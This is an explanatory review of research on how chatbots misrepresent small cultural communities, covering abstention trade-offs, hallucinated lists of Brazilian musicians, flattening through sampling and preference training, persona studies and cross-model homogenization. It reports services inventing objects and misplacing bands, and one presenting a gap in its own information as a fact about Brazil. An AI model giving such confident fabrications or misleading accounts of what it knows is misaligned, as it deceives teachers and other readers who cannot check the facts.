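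Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models tested, and it also graded the answers. Human annotators checked 600 of its grades and agreed with 98% of them. They also agreed with 98% of the grades it gave its own answers, so bias toward itself probably doesn't explain its lead. But the annotators checked only whether an answer matched the reference answer, so their check would not have caught errors in the references. One reference answer in the paper gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal. That happened in 1815, so unless the date is only a misprint, a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

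All 11 languages in the test have millions of speakers. The test leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, as well as any language spoken by a people of only 20,000, though a few questions, like the one about the gong, concern small groups within the larger countries. Every question needed a published source, so the test can't cover customs that nobody has written down. Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy rises with the amount of local text in training. In a small side test with only 84 French questions, a French-oriented model got 11 right (13.1%), while a general model of the same size got 3 right (3.6%). The difference is in the same direction as what Takase and Honda found for Japanese, and it suggests that models would do worse on a community with much less text.

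### Declining to answer or getting it wrong

GPT-5.5 declined to give a definite answer to only 1.7% of the MSQA questions and got 43.2% wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 38.8% and got 21.7% wrong. Over 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 would give about 22 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, but also about 16 fewer right ones.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. GPT-5.5 has the higher F score, 55.6 to 49.0. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude Opus 4.7 leads 17.8 to 11.9. The two would tie if a wrong answer lost about 0.73 points. A student who will check the answer in a library might prefer GPT-5.5, but someone about to visit a bereaved family might prefer no answer to a wrong one.

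The F score itself rewards a lot of guessing. It equals 2*r* / (1 + *t*), where *r* is the share of all questions that a model gets right and *t* is the share it tries to answer. One more guess therefore raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F score, which is about 28% for GPT-5.5. A developer who tuned a model to climb this ranking would get one that answers many questions it will probably get wrong.

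Models can also decline to answer more often in some languages than in others. Claude Opus 4.7 had an F score of 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had 43.9 and 51.0. A new version is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, so it probably declined most of the questions in those languages. A Thai speaker would then avoid many errors but learn very little. Declining would be more useful if the model did it when it didn't know the answer, which depends on whether its confidence indicates when it should decline.

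*All evaluations*, by the company Artificial Analysis, reports a similar trade-off on a general-knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. In its spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, at 57%, but its net score was 20, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer on MSQA gives the same order.

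Newer models do much better on this test. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra reached a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 43. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis gives two versions of Gemini 4 a hallucination rate of 4%, which is wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. The same calculation for MSQA gives 96% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the newest models may be far more likely to decline to answer.

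But a low rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. In an earlier version of the ranking, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined most questions. The test also doesn't focus on culture, and nobody seems to have published MSQA results for the newest models. Those models would probably beat the mid-2026 scores, but better general knowledge doesn't necessarily include knowledge of Murut Kolor funerals.

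### A musician from every Brazilian state

Each MSQA question calls for a single fact, but a teacher preparing a class may want a whole list. In September and October 2025, Silva tested the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and two Brazilian services, Amazônia IA and Maritaca AI. Silva asked for lists of Indigenous musicians, Black musicians and musicians in general, with up to 50 words about each person, and made each request five times per service.

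Silva counted the responses that contained at least one error, such as a wrong state, genre or name. A statement that the service could find no artist also counted as an error. The marking was otherwise lenient. Caetano Veloso, who is from Bahia, could represent Rio de Janeiro because he had lived there, and an Indigenous musician could represent any state where their people live. Errors appeared in 77.1% of the responses about musicians in general, 87.5% of those about Black musicians and 98% of those about Indigenous musicians. Alana gives the last figure as 100%, although Silva reports one response without an error.

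The 77% and 98% figures are the shares of lists with at least one error, not the shares of musicians who were wrong. A complete list has 27 entries, one for each of the 26 states and one for the Federal District. If each entry independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 75% of lists would contain an error. With a 13% chance, about 98% would. The real error rates per musician were probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst lists. For Indigenous musicians, Silva found error rates of 71% to 83% in each of Brazil's five regions, even though a region has only three to nine entries. For musicians in general, the lowest regional rate was 37%, in the Southeast, which includes São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro.

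The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Seven services and five rounds should give 35 responses to each request, and 27 out of 35 is 77.1%. But no whole number out of 35 gives 87.5%, so Silva must have used a different total for Black musicians. With so few responses, the small differences between the groups matter less than the fact that most responses contained an error.

Many of the errors came with convincing details. Amazônia IA placed Banda Eva, a band from Bahia, in Santa Catarina and gave its city of origin as Curitiba, which is the capital of a different state. DeepSeek placed Cidadão Instigado, a band from Ceará, in the Amazon and wrongly described it as an instrumental rock band. When Silva asked for objects for a mathematics class, Amazônia IA listed a nonexistent one, the "Abacaxi de Palhaço", described as a traditional Afro-Brazilian straw toy whose symmetries would help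 to teach geometry.

Other responses were explicit about missing information. In the South, 34% of responses about Black musicians and 29% of those about Indigenous musicians stated that none were found for most of the region's states. This never happened when Silva asked about musicians in general. It makes sense to count these responses as failures, since the teacher still has no names, but a reader can at least see that something is missing. The wording can still be misleading, as when Amazônia IA answered that not every state has recognized Indigenous artists, which presents a gap in its information as a fact about Brazil.

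Silva also asked the services for lesson plans that included an example of a Brazilian professional. The 35 responses to this general request named 23 different people, while those about Indigenous professionals named only 8. When Silva asked for objects related to mathematics without mentioning any group, none of the 35 responses included anything from Indigenous culture, and the only African examples were the Egyptian pyramids.

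No service warned that its answers might be unsuitable for schoolwork, and few answers acknowledged any limits. One offered to turn its text into a list ready to hand in. A warning might not have changed what teachers did, but without one they could judge the answers only by the text. The task was also easier than a question about one small people, because the answers could name a musician from any Indigenous people in the state.

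### When the failure is easy to see

Some failures are obvious even to a reader who can't check the facts. For a 2025 Inter-American Development Bank report, *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas*, Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in seven Indigenous languages of the Americas. They found that 54% of the answers seemed correct, 35% were in a different language from the question, and 11% mixed languages or repeated the same words in a loop.

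Lucas and colleagues also scored the models on expression, comprehension and cultural fit, with Spanish set at 10. Basque averaged 6.9, Quechua 3.7, Nahuatl 3.4, Guaraní 2.8, Aymara 2.5 and K'iche' 1.3. Quechua has about ten times as many speakers as Basque, but Basque has about 60 times as much web content. The amount of text again seems to matter more than the number of speakers.

The scores are only a rough guide, and today's models would probably do better. Lucas and colleagues used machine translation to write the questions, so a model may have failed because the question was garbled. They also judged some answers by translating them back into Spanish. They thank interpreters of five of the languages, but none of K'iche', which scored lowest. Most of the scores measure how well a model handles a language, not whether it gets facts about the speakers right.

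When a model answers a question in Quechua with a loop of repeated words, the user can tell that something has gone wrong. A fluent Spanish answer about how Quechua speakers mourn gives no such warning, even if the model knows just as little. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) tested models on the culture of Igbo speakers, who number in the tens of millions and live mainly in Nigeria, using questions drawn from Igbo cultural sources and checked by native speakers. Most models already showed a severe lack of cultural knowledge in English, and it did not become significantly worse in Igbo. The main decline in Igbo was in the quality of the language. If future models learn to write better Igbo or Quechua without learning more about the people who speak them, those speakers will lose that warning too.

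## How descriptions make a community look more uniform than it is

A chatbot can mislead readers about a community without getting any facts wrong. Suppose it writes that families in the invented community usually mourn for seven days. This is true of 60% of families, but readers wouldn't guess that the other 40% do something else, or that one family in seven mourns for a year. This is *flattening*, which means describing a group as more uniform than it is. A test like MSQA can't detect flattening because it has only one reference answer for each question, so it would mark "seven days" as right every time.

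### How one custom crowds out the others

Web pages about the invented community would probably leave out some of its customs, but a model can make the community look too uniform even if the pages cover every one. Suppose the pages mentioned each mourning custom in proportion to how common it is, and a model learned those proportions exactly. It would give "seven days" a probability of 0.6, "forty days" 0.25, "a year" 0.14 and the fourth custom 0.01. If the software always picks the most likely answer, everyone who asks how long the community mourns will read "seven days", even though the model has learned the other three customs.

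Software can instead draw answers at random, and a setting called *temperature* (*T*) controls how random they are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.0196 and 0.0001. These add up to 0.4422, and dividing each by that total gives the last column of the table.

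| Custom | Share of families | Share of answers if the software picks the likeliest | Share of answers after squaring and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 60% | 100% | 81% |
| Forty days | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| A year | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| Fourth custom | 1% | 0% | 0.02% |

The fourth custom falls from one answer in 100 to about one in 4,400. The chance that two readers get the same custom rises from 44% to 68%.

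Sampling at a temperature of 1 would preserve each custom's share across many answers, but it wouldn't help any one reader much. Of 100 people who ask, about 60 would read that the community mourns for seven days and 14 that it mourns for a year. Each would learn of only one custom and might assume that everyone follows it.

Always picking the model's most likely answer causes no such loss when that answer lists all the customs, as in "most families mourn for seven days, many for forty, some for a year, and a few follow another custom". Readers are more likely to get such a list if they ask "How do mourning customs differ between families?" than if they ask "How long do they mourn?", which can be answered with a single number. But few readers will ask how customs differ unless they already suspect that they do.

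### How preference training can sharpen answers

Training on human preferences can narrow the answers further. Developers usually train the model to earn high predicted scores from raters, with a penalty for moving far from its original probabilities. If *p* is an answer's original probability, *r* its score and β the strength of the penalty, the best compromise makes the answer's new probability proportional to *p* × exp(*r*/β). Answers with equal scores stay in the same proportion to each other. But raters may prefer answers that sound familiar, which are often the ones that were already likely. If an answer's score is β × log *p*, its new probability is proportional to *p*², the same squaring as in the table.

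Preference training can make a model's descriptions more uniform or less. Suppose a model answers only "seven days" half the time and lists all four customs the other half. If the bare answer scores higher by β, training reduces the list's share to 27%. If developers instruct raters to reward the list, and it scores higher by β instead, its share rises to 73%.

There is little direct evidence about which of these happens in practice. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tested models on text in different varieties of English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed about 10% of cultural markers on average, and they removed politeness conventions and honorifics more often than distinctive words. The outputs often kept the meaning, so a check of their content could miss the loss. The removal rate varied almost sixfold between models, which the paper attributes to training data and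 preference training rather than model size. But finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't easily isolate one cause. Testing the same model before and after preference training would be more informative. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how training shapes models, lists as an open problem which cultures models distort most and how this depends on choices made after pretraining.

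### Chatbots that speak as members

Much of the research on flattening asks a chatbot to speak as a member of a group. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored in July and August 2023. All four models are now several generations old. Each prompt told the model to speak as one of 16 identities in the United States, such as a Black woman, a member of Generation Z or a person with impaired vision.

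The researchers also recruited 3,200 people through an online platform. Some answered the questions as members of a group, and others wrote about or imitated a group they did not belong to. For each group, the researchers collected 100 answers from each source and tested whether the models sounded more like members or like outsiders. In one version of the test, software turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model answer, the researchers found the closest member answer and the closest outsider answer, and compared the two distances. They used six such measures on four models, for a total of 24 comparisons for each group on each question.

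When asked what life is like for a group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision, and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 of 48 for white people. The effect did not appear in tasks that involved judging whether a message was offensive or rewording a text more positively.

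When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see images of the crowds at the border. The answer sounds like an outsider's imitation, since a sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes a blind person's every opinion. Wang and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention their own identity when they write online, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. Outsiders may have written nearly all such text about a community that models barely observe. Models could therefore sound even more like outsiders when they speak as its members, although the study included no such community.

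To test for flattening, the researchers used four measures of how varied a set of answers was:

- the share of words and word pairs in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other answers
- the average difference in meaning between two answers
- the total variance of the numbers that represent meaning
- how many of five multiple-choice options the answers covered

The models' answers were less varied than the members' for almost every group, model and measure. In 100 answers, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of the five multiple-choice options. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring a non-binary person's pronouns, as though all non-binary people used "they". One human participant used both "he" and "they". The multiple-choice measure is the weakest of the four, because people chose the option that matched their own answer,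 while GPT-3.5 chose the option for the models' answers.

Training models to produce likely text, which Wang and colleagues blame for the uniformity, can't fully explain it. A model that learned its text perfectly would give answers as varied as the text at a temperature of 1, the setting the researchers used. Some of the variety must be lost for other reasons, perhaps because few community members wrote the text, because the model learned it imperfectly or because of later training. Training models to be cautious doesn't fully explain the uniformity either, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralizing answers from its training examples, was also less varied than people.

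The study also tested some remedies. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced more unusual words, but only because the text became incoherent, and the answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre worked better. Names distinctive of Black Americans often moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way, and Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names made less difference for white people. This remedy depends on the model having been trained on text by people with such names, and members of a small community may not have put such text online.

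### Gospel music and abuelas

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Pennsylvania State University, compared chatbot characters with real people of the same background. The researchers asked 141 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day," and kept 126 participants after removing responses that might have been AI-written. They then told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 to answer the same questions as a person of the same race, with some versions of the prompt adding details such as age, gender and occupation. Using four versions of the prompt and three models, they produced 1,512 characters. They collected the last of the models' answers in May 2025, so the models are newer than those Wang and colleagues used, but not current.

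The characters talked about their race or heritage much more than the people did. Words such as "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) stood out in the Hispanic characters' answers, while the Hispanic participants' most distinctive words included "people", "like", "work" and "day". Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes one character, a 50-year-old African American woman, who talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real woman of that age might mention one or two of these, but people generally didn't mention all of them.

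Part of this difference comes from the prompts, which specified the race to portray, while the survey only asked people to describe themselves. A person given instructions that began "You are a Black woman" would probably mention race more often too. But the prompts for white characters also specified their race, and those characters used fewer racially coded words, so the chatbots seem to treat being white as the default and other identities as something to emphasize.

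The Hispanic characters were also more positive than Hispanic people, with average sentiment scores of 0.81 and 0.48. A developer who checks only for insults would find little wrong with positive text, such as a warm paragraph about resilience and roots. The characters' answers were also somewhat less diverse, scoring 1.71 against 1.91 for people.

Native Americans are the group in this study closest to a small community. The distinctive words of the Native American characters included "ancestors", "traditions" and "wisdom", while those of the 22 Native American participants included "time", "try" and "help". These 22 people represented hundreds of nations, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would distinguish Navajo from Lakota customs. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier work. In a 2024 paper by Lee, Montgomery and Lai, ChatGPT portrayed socially subordinate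 groups as more homogeneous than dominant ones, but a 2025 paper by Sethi and others found that models can produce varied descriptions without significant linguistic bias.

Wang and colleagues, like the Penn State researchers, asked a model to speak as a member of a group, which is different from asking it to describe the group. A woman in the invented community can truthfully say that her family mourned for seven days, and nobody expects her to mention the other customs. Flattening appears only when many such characters give the same answer. A description can mention several customs, so a model that produces stereotyped characters might still describe a group well if a user asks how its members differ.

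### Descriptions of fifty cities

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and two colleagues at Google had PaLM, a Google model, describe 50 large cities. They used five prompts, such as "Can you describe Lagos?", and collected ten answers to each prompt for each city, or 2,500 descriptions in total. In December 2022, eleven professional data labelers in India marked the themes in the descriptions. Three labelers reviewed each description, and a theme counted as present if at least two of them marked it.

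The researchers focused on two themes, culture (such as art, architecture, museums and language) and economy (such as business, growth and poverty). Eight of the ten cities with the most descriptions about culture were in the West, while nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities with the most descriptions about the economy were in Africa or Asia. The researchers link this to Western media's old pattern of portraying the global North as a place of culture and the South as a place to develop.

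A description could follow this pattern without containing an error. One about Mogadishu calls it the capital of Somalia and then goes straight to the civil war. Both facts are true, but a reader would learn nothing about the city's poets or its food.

Labelers found the theme of culture in only 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities, although one of the five prompts specifically asked about the city's culture. The model may rarely have mentioned culture unless asked, or the labelers may have missed some of what it wrote. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that labelers may lack the knowledge to judge such different places. The labelers' instructions, which gave museums and architecture as examples of culture, could also have led them to overlook a street market or a style of dancing.

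In a second study, the researchers asked PaLM 2, a later model, questions such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Its 280 answers recommended no cities in eight of the world's 22 regions, including West, East and Central Africa. Every recommendation in Northern Europe was London, and 94% of those in Western Europe included Paris. South Asian cities appeared mainly in answers to questions about spiritual journeys. Paris is a reasonable suggestion for any one art lover, but asking for a single city favors the most famous one, just as asking how long people mourn favors seven days.

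Each study tested only one model, and both models are old. The researchers studied cities, all with far more than 20,000 people. The method would still work for small communities. Researchers could collect many descriptions of one people and have its members mark which parts of their lives appear and which are missing.

### "They mourn for seven days"

Many descriptions of groups consist of *generics*, which are statements about a category that leave out how many of its members they apply to. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. "They mourn for seven days" also allows exceptions, so a family that mourns for a year doesn't prove it false. But a reader may take it to mean that almost everyone in the community mourns for seven days.

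People differ in how broadly they read generics. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how ordinary people, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Ordinary people thought such findings applied more widely than most scientists did, and the two chatbots rated them as wider still. If the same holds for customs, a careful ethnographer could write "they mourn for seven days" with exceptions in mind, and a chatbot and its readers could both miss the exceptions. This is a guess, because the study was about scientific findings.

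The way a question is asked can also lead to generics. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, criticize a popular test of cultural knowledge for asking questions such as what young people in Spain usually drink at nightclubs. People from the same country can reasonably disagree about this, and the question encourages a picturesque answer. They also cite a finding from another test that models often struggle with questions that have several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. A question about how a community mourns could cause the same difficulty.

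Banning generics about groups is one possible response, but a chatbot would then need numbers, and nobody has counted how many families follow each mourning custom in most small communities. The chatbot would have to invent percentages or say only that "some families mourn for seven days". That sentence is nearly useless to a visitor who wants to know when to bring food, because it would be true even if only 1% of families did so. The visitor needs to know what is usual. Members use generics as well. A woman who says "we mourn for seven days" may be stating a rule that she thinks everyone should follow, even if she knows that many don't, and a percentage would leave out that rule.

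A ban on generics could also make it harder to describe injustice, since "the police stop them more often" is a generic too. In *How should AI talk about us?*, Zhu (2026) asks whether AI can give information about groups that is both truthful and helpful to justice in a world full of discrimination. A rule about grammar can't settle that, because the same form of sentence can express a stereotype or a legitimate complaint.

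Allowing generic statements freely can make a community look more uniform than it is. Such statements are short and hard to refute, so they suit a chatbot that has little evidence. After reading ten of them, a reader may imagine a typical family that follows all ten customs. If each custom held for 60% of families and the customs were independent, only about 0.6% of families would follow all ten. A model can reduce this false impression by mentioning an exception in the next sentence, but only if it has learned of one.

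### Would an outsider do better?

A guidebook would probably also say that the community mourns for seven days, and most people who have never been there couldn't say anything about it. So it may be unfair to compare chatbots only with members of the community, since many readers would otherwise rely on another outsider. Wang and colleagues found that models often resemble outsiders, which partly supports this argument. If a chatbot writes much like the people who wrote the guidebooks, readers may be no worse off than before.

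Outsiders sometimes write less stereotypical descriptions than language models do. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-written descriptions of imaginary technology users with ten by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience writing them. Participants found the AI-written ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. The sample was small, and none of the descriptions were of communities.

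Models predict everyday norms in the United States very well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 555 situations are, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5 beat 97.8% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%. However, the models estimated the average while participants gave their own views, and someone with an unusual view may still judge the average correctly. Strimling and colleagues reply that a person who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared standard. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made the comparison fairer by having 320 people estimate the averages. Six models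 still clearly outperformed the average person.

But a model can predict the average well and still make a group look uniform. A model that guesses "seven days" for every family in the invented community will be right 60% of the time. Members who assume that other families mourn as their own does will be right only 44% of the time on average. The model is more accurate even though it never mentions any variety. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans which of two lives they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, perhaps for a similar reason.

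Models do worse when they have to distinguish between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, had four models estimate the average ratings of 150 situations, such as kissing in a public park, in 90 societies, and compared the estimates with a survey of 25,422 people. The second column of the table shows how far apart the models placed the societies, as a share of the spread in the survey. The third shows how well the models identified which societies were more accepting, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last shows the share of a society's own respondents whose ratings were further from its average than the model's estimates were, averaged over the 90 societies.

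| Model | Spread between societies | Correlation with the survey | Respondents the model beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% |

Models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behavior such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more about differences over vulgar behavior. Prompts in local languages helped somewhat, but no model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Two peoples who share a language may therefore look more alike than they are, which would be a serious problem for small communities with larger neighbors.

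The small spread may be reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about individual societies should guess close to the overall average. Bolder guesses would usually miss by more. With a correlation of 0.27, the guesses with the smallest average squared error would have about 27% of the true spread. The models' estimates were spread more widely than that, so they weren't too close to the average for that level of correlation. But a reader who sees similar numbers for two countries may conclude that their norms are similar, when the model just had little information about them.

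The last column shows that the models were often closer to a society's average than a typical respondent was. Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than 82% of respondents on average, but only 17% in the society where it did worst. The models were run with different settings, so a ranking of them is unreliable. Respondents again gave their own views, their average age was 28, and about 70% were students. The 90 societies are mostly countries. Gibraltar comes closest in size to a people of 20,000, but it is a British territory that outsiders have written about for centuries.

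Other research suggests that accuracy declines where there is less text. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of life satisfaction with data on 64,000 people in 64 countries, and found larger errors for countries that are underrepresented in training data. Adding information about those countries improved the estimates, but a gap in accuracy remained.

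None of these studies asked outsiders to describe a small community and then compared their answers with a chatbot's. Such a test could ask the outsiders and the chatbot what share of families follow each custom, then check their answers against a survey of the families. It should also let people say they don't know, because an outsider who admits this hasn't made the community look more uniform than it is.

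Readers can also consult more than one outsider. In the follow-up study of American norms, people made larger errors than models, but their errors differed, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. The models' errors were similar across runs and even across models, so averaging helped little. Five guidebook writers who each know less than a chatbot could therefore still teach a reader more than the same chatbot asked five times, as long as the writers didn't all rely on the same source.

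## Whether different models give the same account

A reader who doubts one chatbot's description of the invented community can ask a chatbot from another company, and will probably trust the answer more if both write that the community mourns for seven days. This agreement supports the answer only if the two chatbots would have made different mistakes. If both models learned from the same five visitors' pages, they may repeat the same account. *Homogenization* means that repeated answers, from one model or from several, resemble one another more than people's answers do.

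### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two chatbots each have a 50% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, independently of each other. They are both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time. If they pick wrong options at random, they share a wrong answer about 8% of the time, so an answer that both give is right 75% of the time. But if they choose the same wrong option in 87% of the cases where both are wrong, they share a wrong answer about 22% of the time. A shared answer is then right only 53% of the time, so the reader learns almost nothing from the chatbots' agreement.

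*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who consulted all of them would nearly always have seen the right answer but would often have had no way to recognize it.

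Choosing two good chatbots may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. The questions may partly explain this similarity, because the few that accurate models miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

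Asking one chatbot the same question several times has a similar weakness. Differing answers can reveal a guess, as with the three wrong birthdays for Kalai, but matching answers can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined repeated answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, the repeated answers largely agreed 77% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Models from different companies also shared confident errors more often than chance would predict.

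Each of these questions has one right answer. Descriptions of a community can vary more, because a model has to select what to mention, and two models could select different things.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied questions that allow many good answers, including requests for slogans, stories and explanations. They collected 26,070 of these questions from real chatbot conversations, had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each, and reported on 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers' meanings, again represented as lists of numbers, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

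In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Different models sometimes used the same wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and a chart of the 1,250 answers seemed to show two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

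Some of this repetition comes from how the software picked words. At each step, it could choose only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Suppose a model had learned the invented community's four mourning customs in exactly the right proportions, and each custom were a single token. Under this rule, it could answer "seven days", "forty days" or "a year" but would never mention the fourth custom. Jiang and colleagues also tried a setting meant to produce more variety, but 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

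### How similar is too similar?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the original study's main example and the way it judged similarity. They repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and reanalyzed the original study's answers from 43 models. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each answer compared time to.

Among the newer models' answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) Among the original answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The original answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and the weaver cluster was much smaller than the chart suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers were still concentrated on one idea. They also tested 11 other topics and found that answers about time were among the least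 varied, so time is a poor example of how models usually behave.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline matters more. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with a baseline of about 0.1, the score for answers to unrelated questions. But any two sensible answers to the same question will score far higher, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. If a reader asked how long a community mourns, "They mourn for seven days" and "They mourn for a year" would probably score high too, although they give different lengths of time.

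The original study also didn't measure how much people's answers vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them because they suspected most were AI-written. Without a human comparison, it's hard to say how much repetition is too much. If 60% of families in the invented community follow the seven-day custom, 60 of 100 answers giving "seven days" would match that share, but 95 would overstate it.

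Another measure in the original study has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had an unmistakable style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently.

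Part of the original finding still holds. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. The newer models were about as repetitive as the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Models repeat themselves, but these two papers can't show whether they do so more than people would.

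Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reduced repetition a little. When they asked for startling imagery, or told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Trying this with facts is risky, because a chatbot told to avoid the obvious answer about mourning might invent a custom.

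### Comparing models with people

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They took 390 open questions in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers, and had 23 models answer each question 50 times. They measured similarity in the same way as the original study. Average similarity was 0.657 between two people, 0.750 between two different models, and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. Switching chatbots should therefore give a reader more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking two people.

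The human baseline is limited because it has only three answers per question, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, answers from a single model were still much more alike than people's, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison between different models with the shortened answers. The study tested only models with openly available parameters, so it doesn't cover the ones behind the most popular chatbots.

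Different models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, the only language in the study with little training text. Some of the variety in Basque came from very small models that wrote gibberish, since incoherent answers rarely resemble each other. However, the wider pattern remained after excluding combinations of model and language that often produced text in the wrong language. The better a model could translate into a language, the more its own answers in that language resembled one another, compared with people's. This association doesn't show that better language skills cause less variety.

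If the pattern extends to smaller languages, models may give more uniform answers as they learn to write those languages well. Varied answers in a language that a model handles badly would not be reassuring, since the differences might just be mistakes. Most outsiders will ask about the invented community in English or another large language, where models write well and already give similar answers. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) found a similar convergence in stories that models wrote from proverbs in 15 languages. Different models interpreted the proverbs in very similar ways, possibly because they treated each one as a general moral lesson and gave less weight to its local setting.

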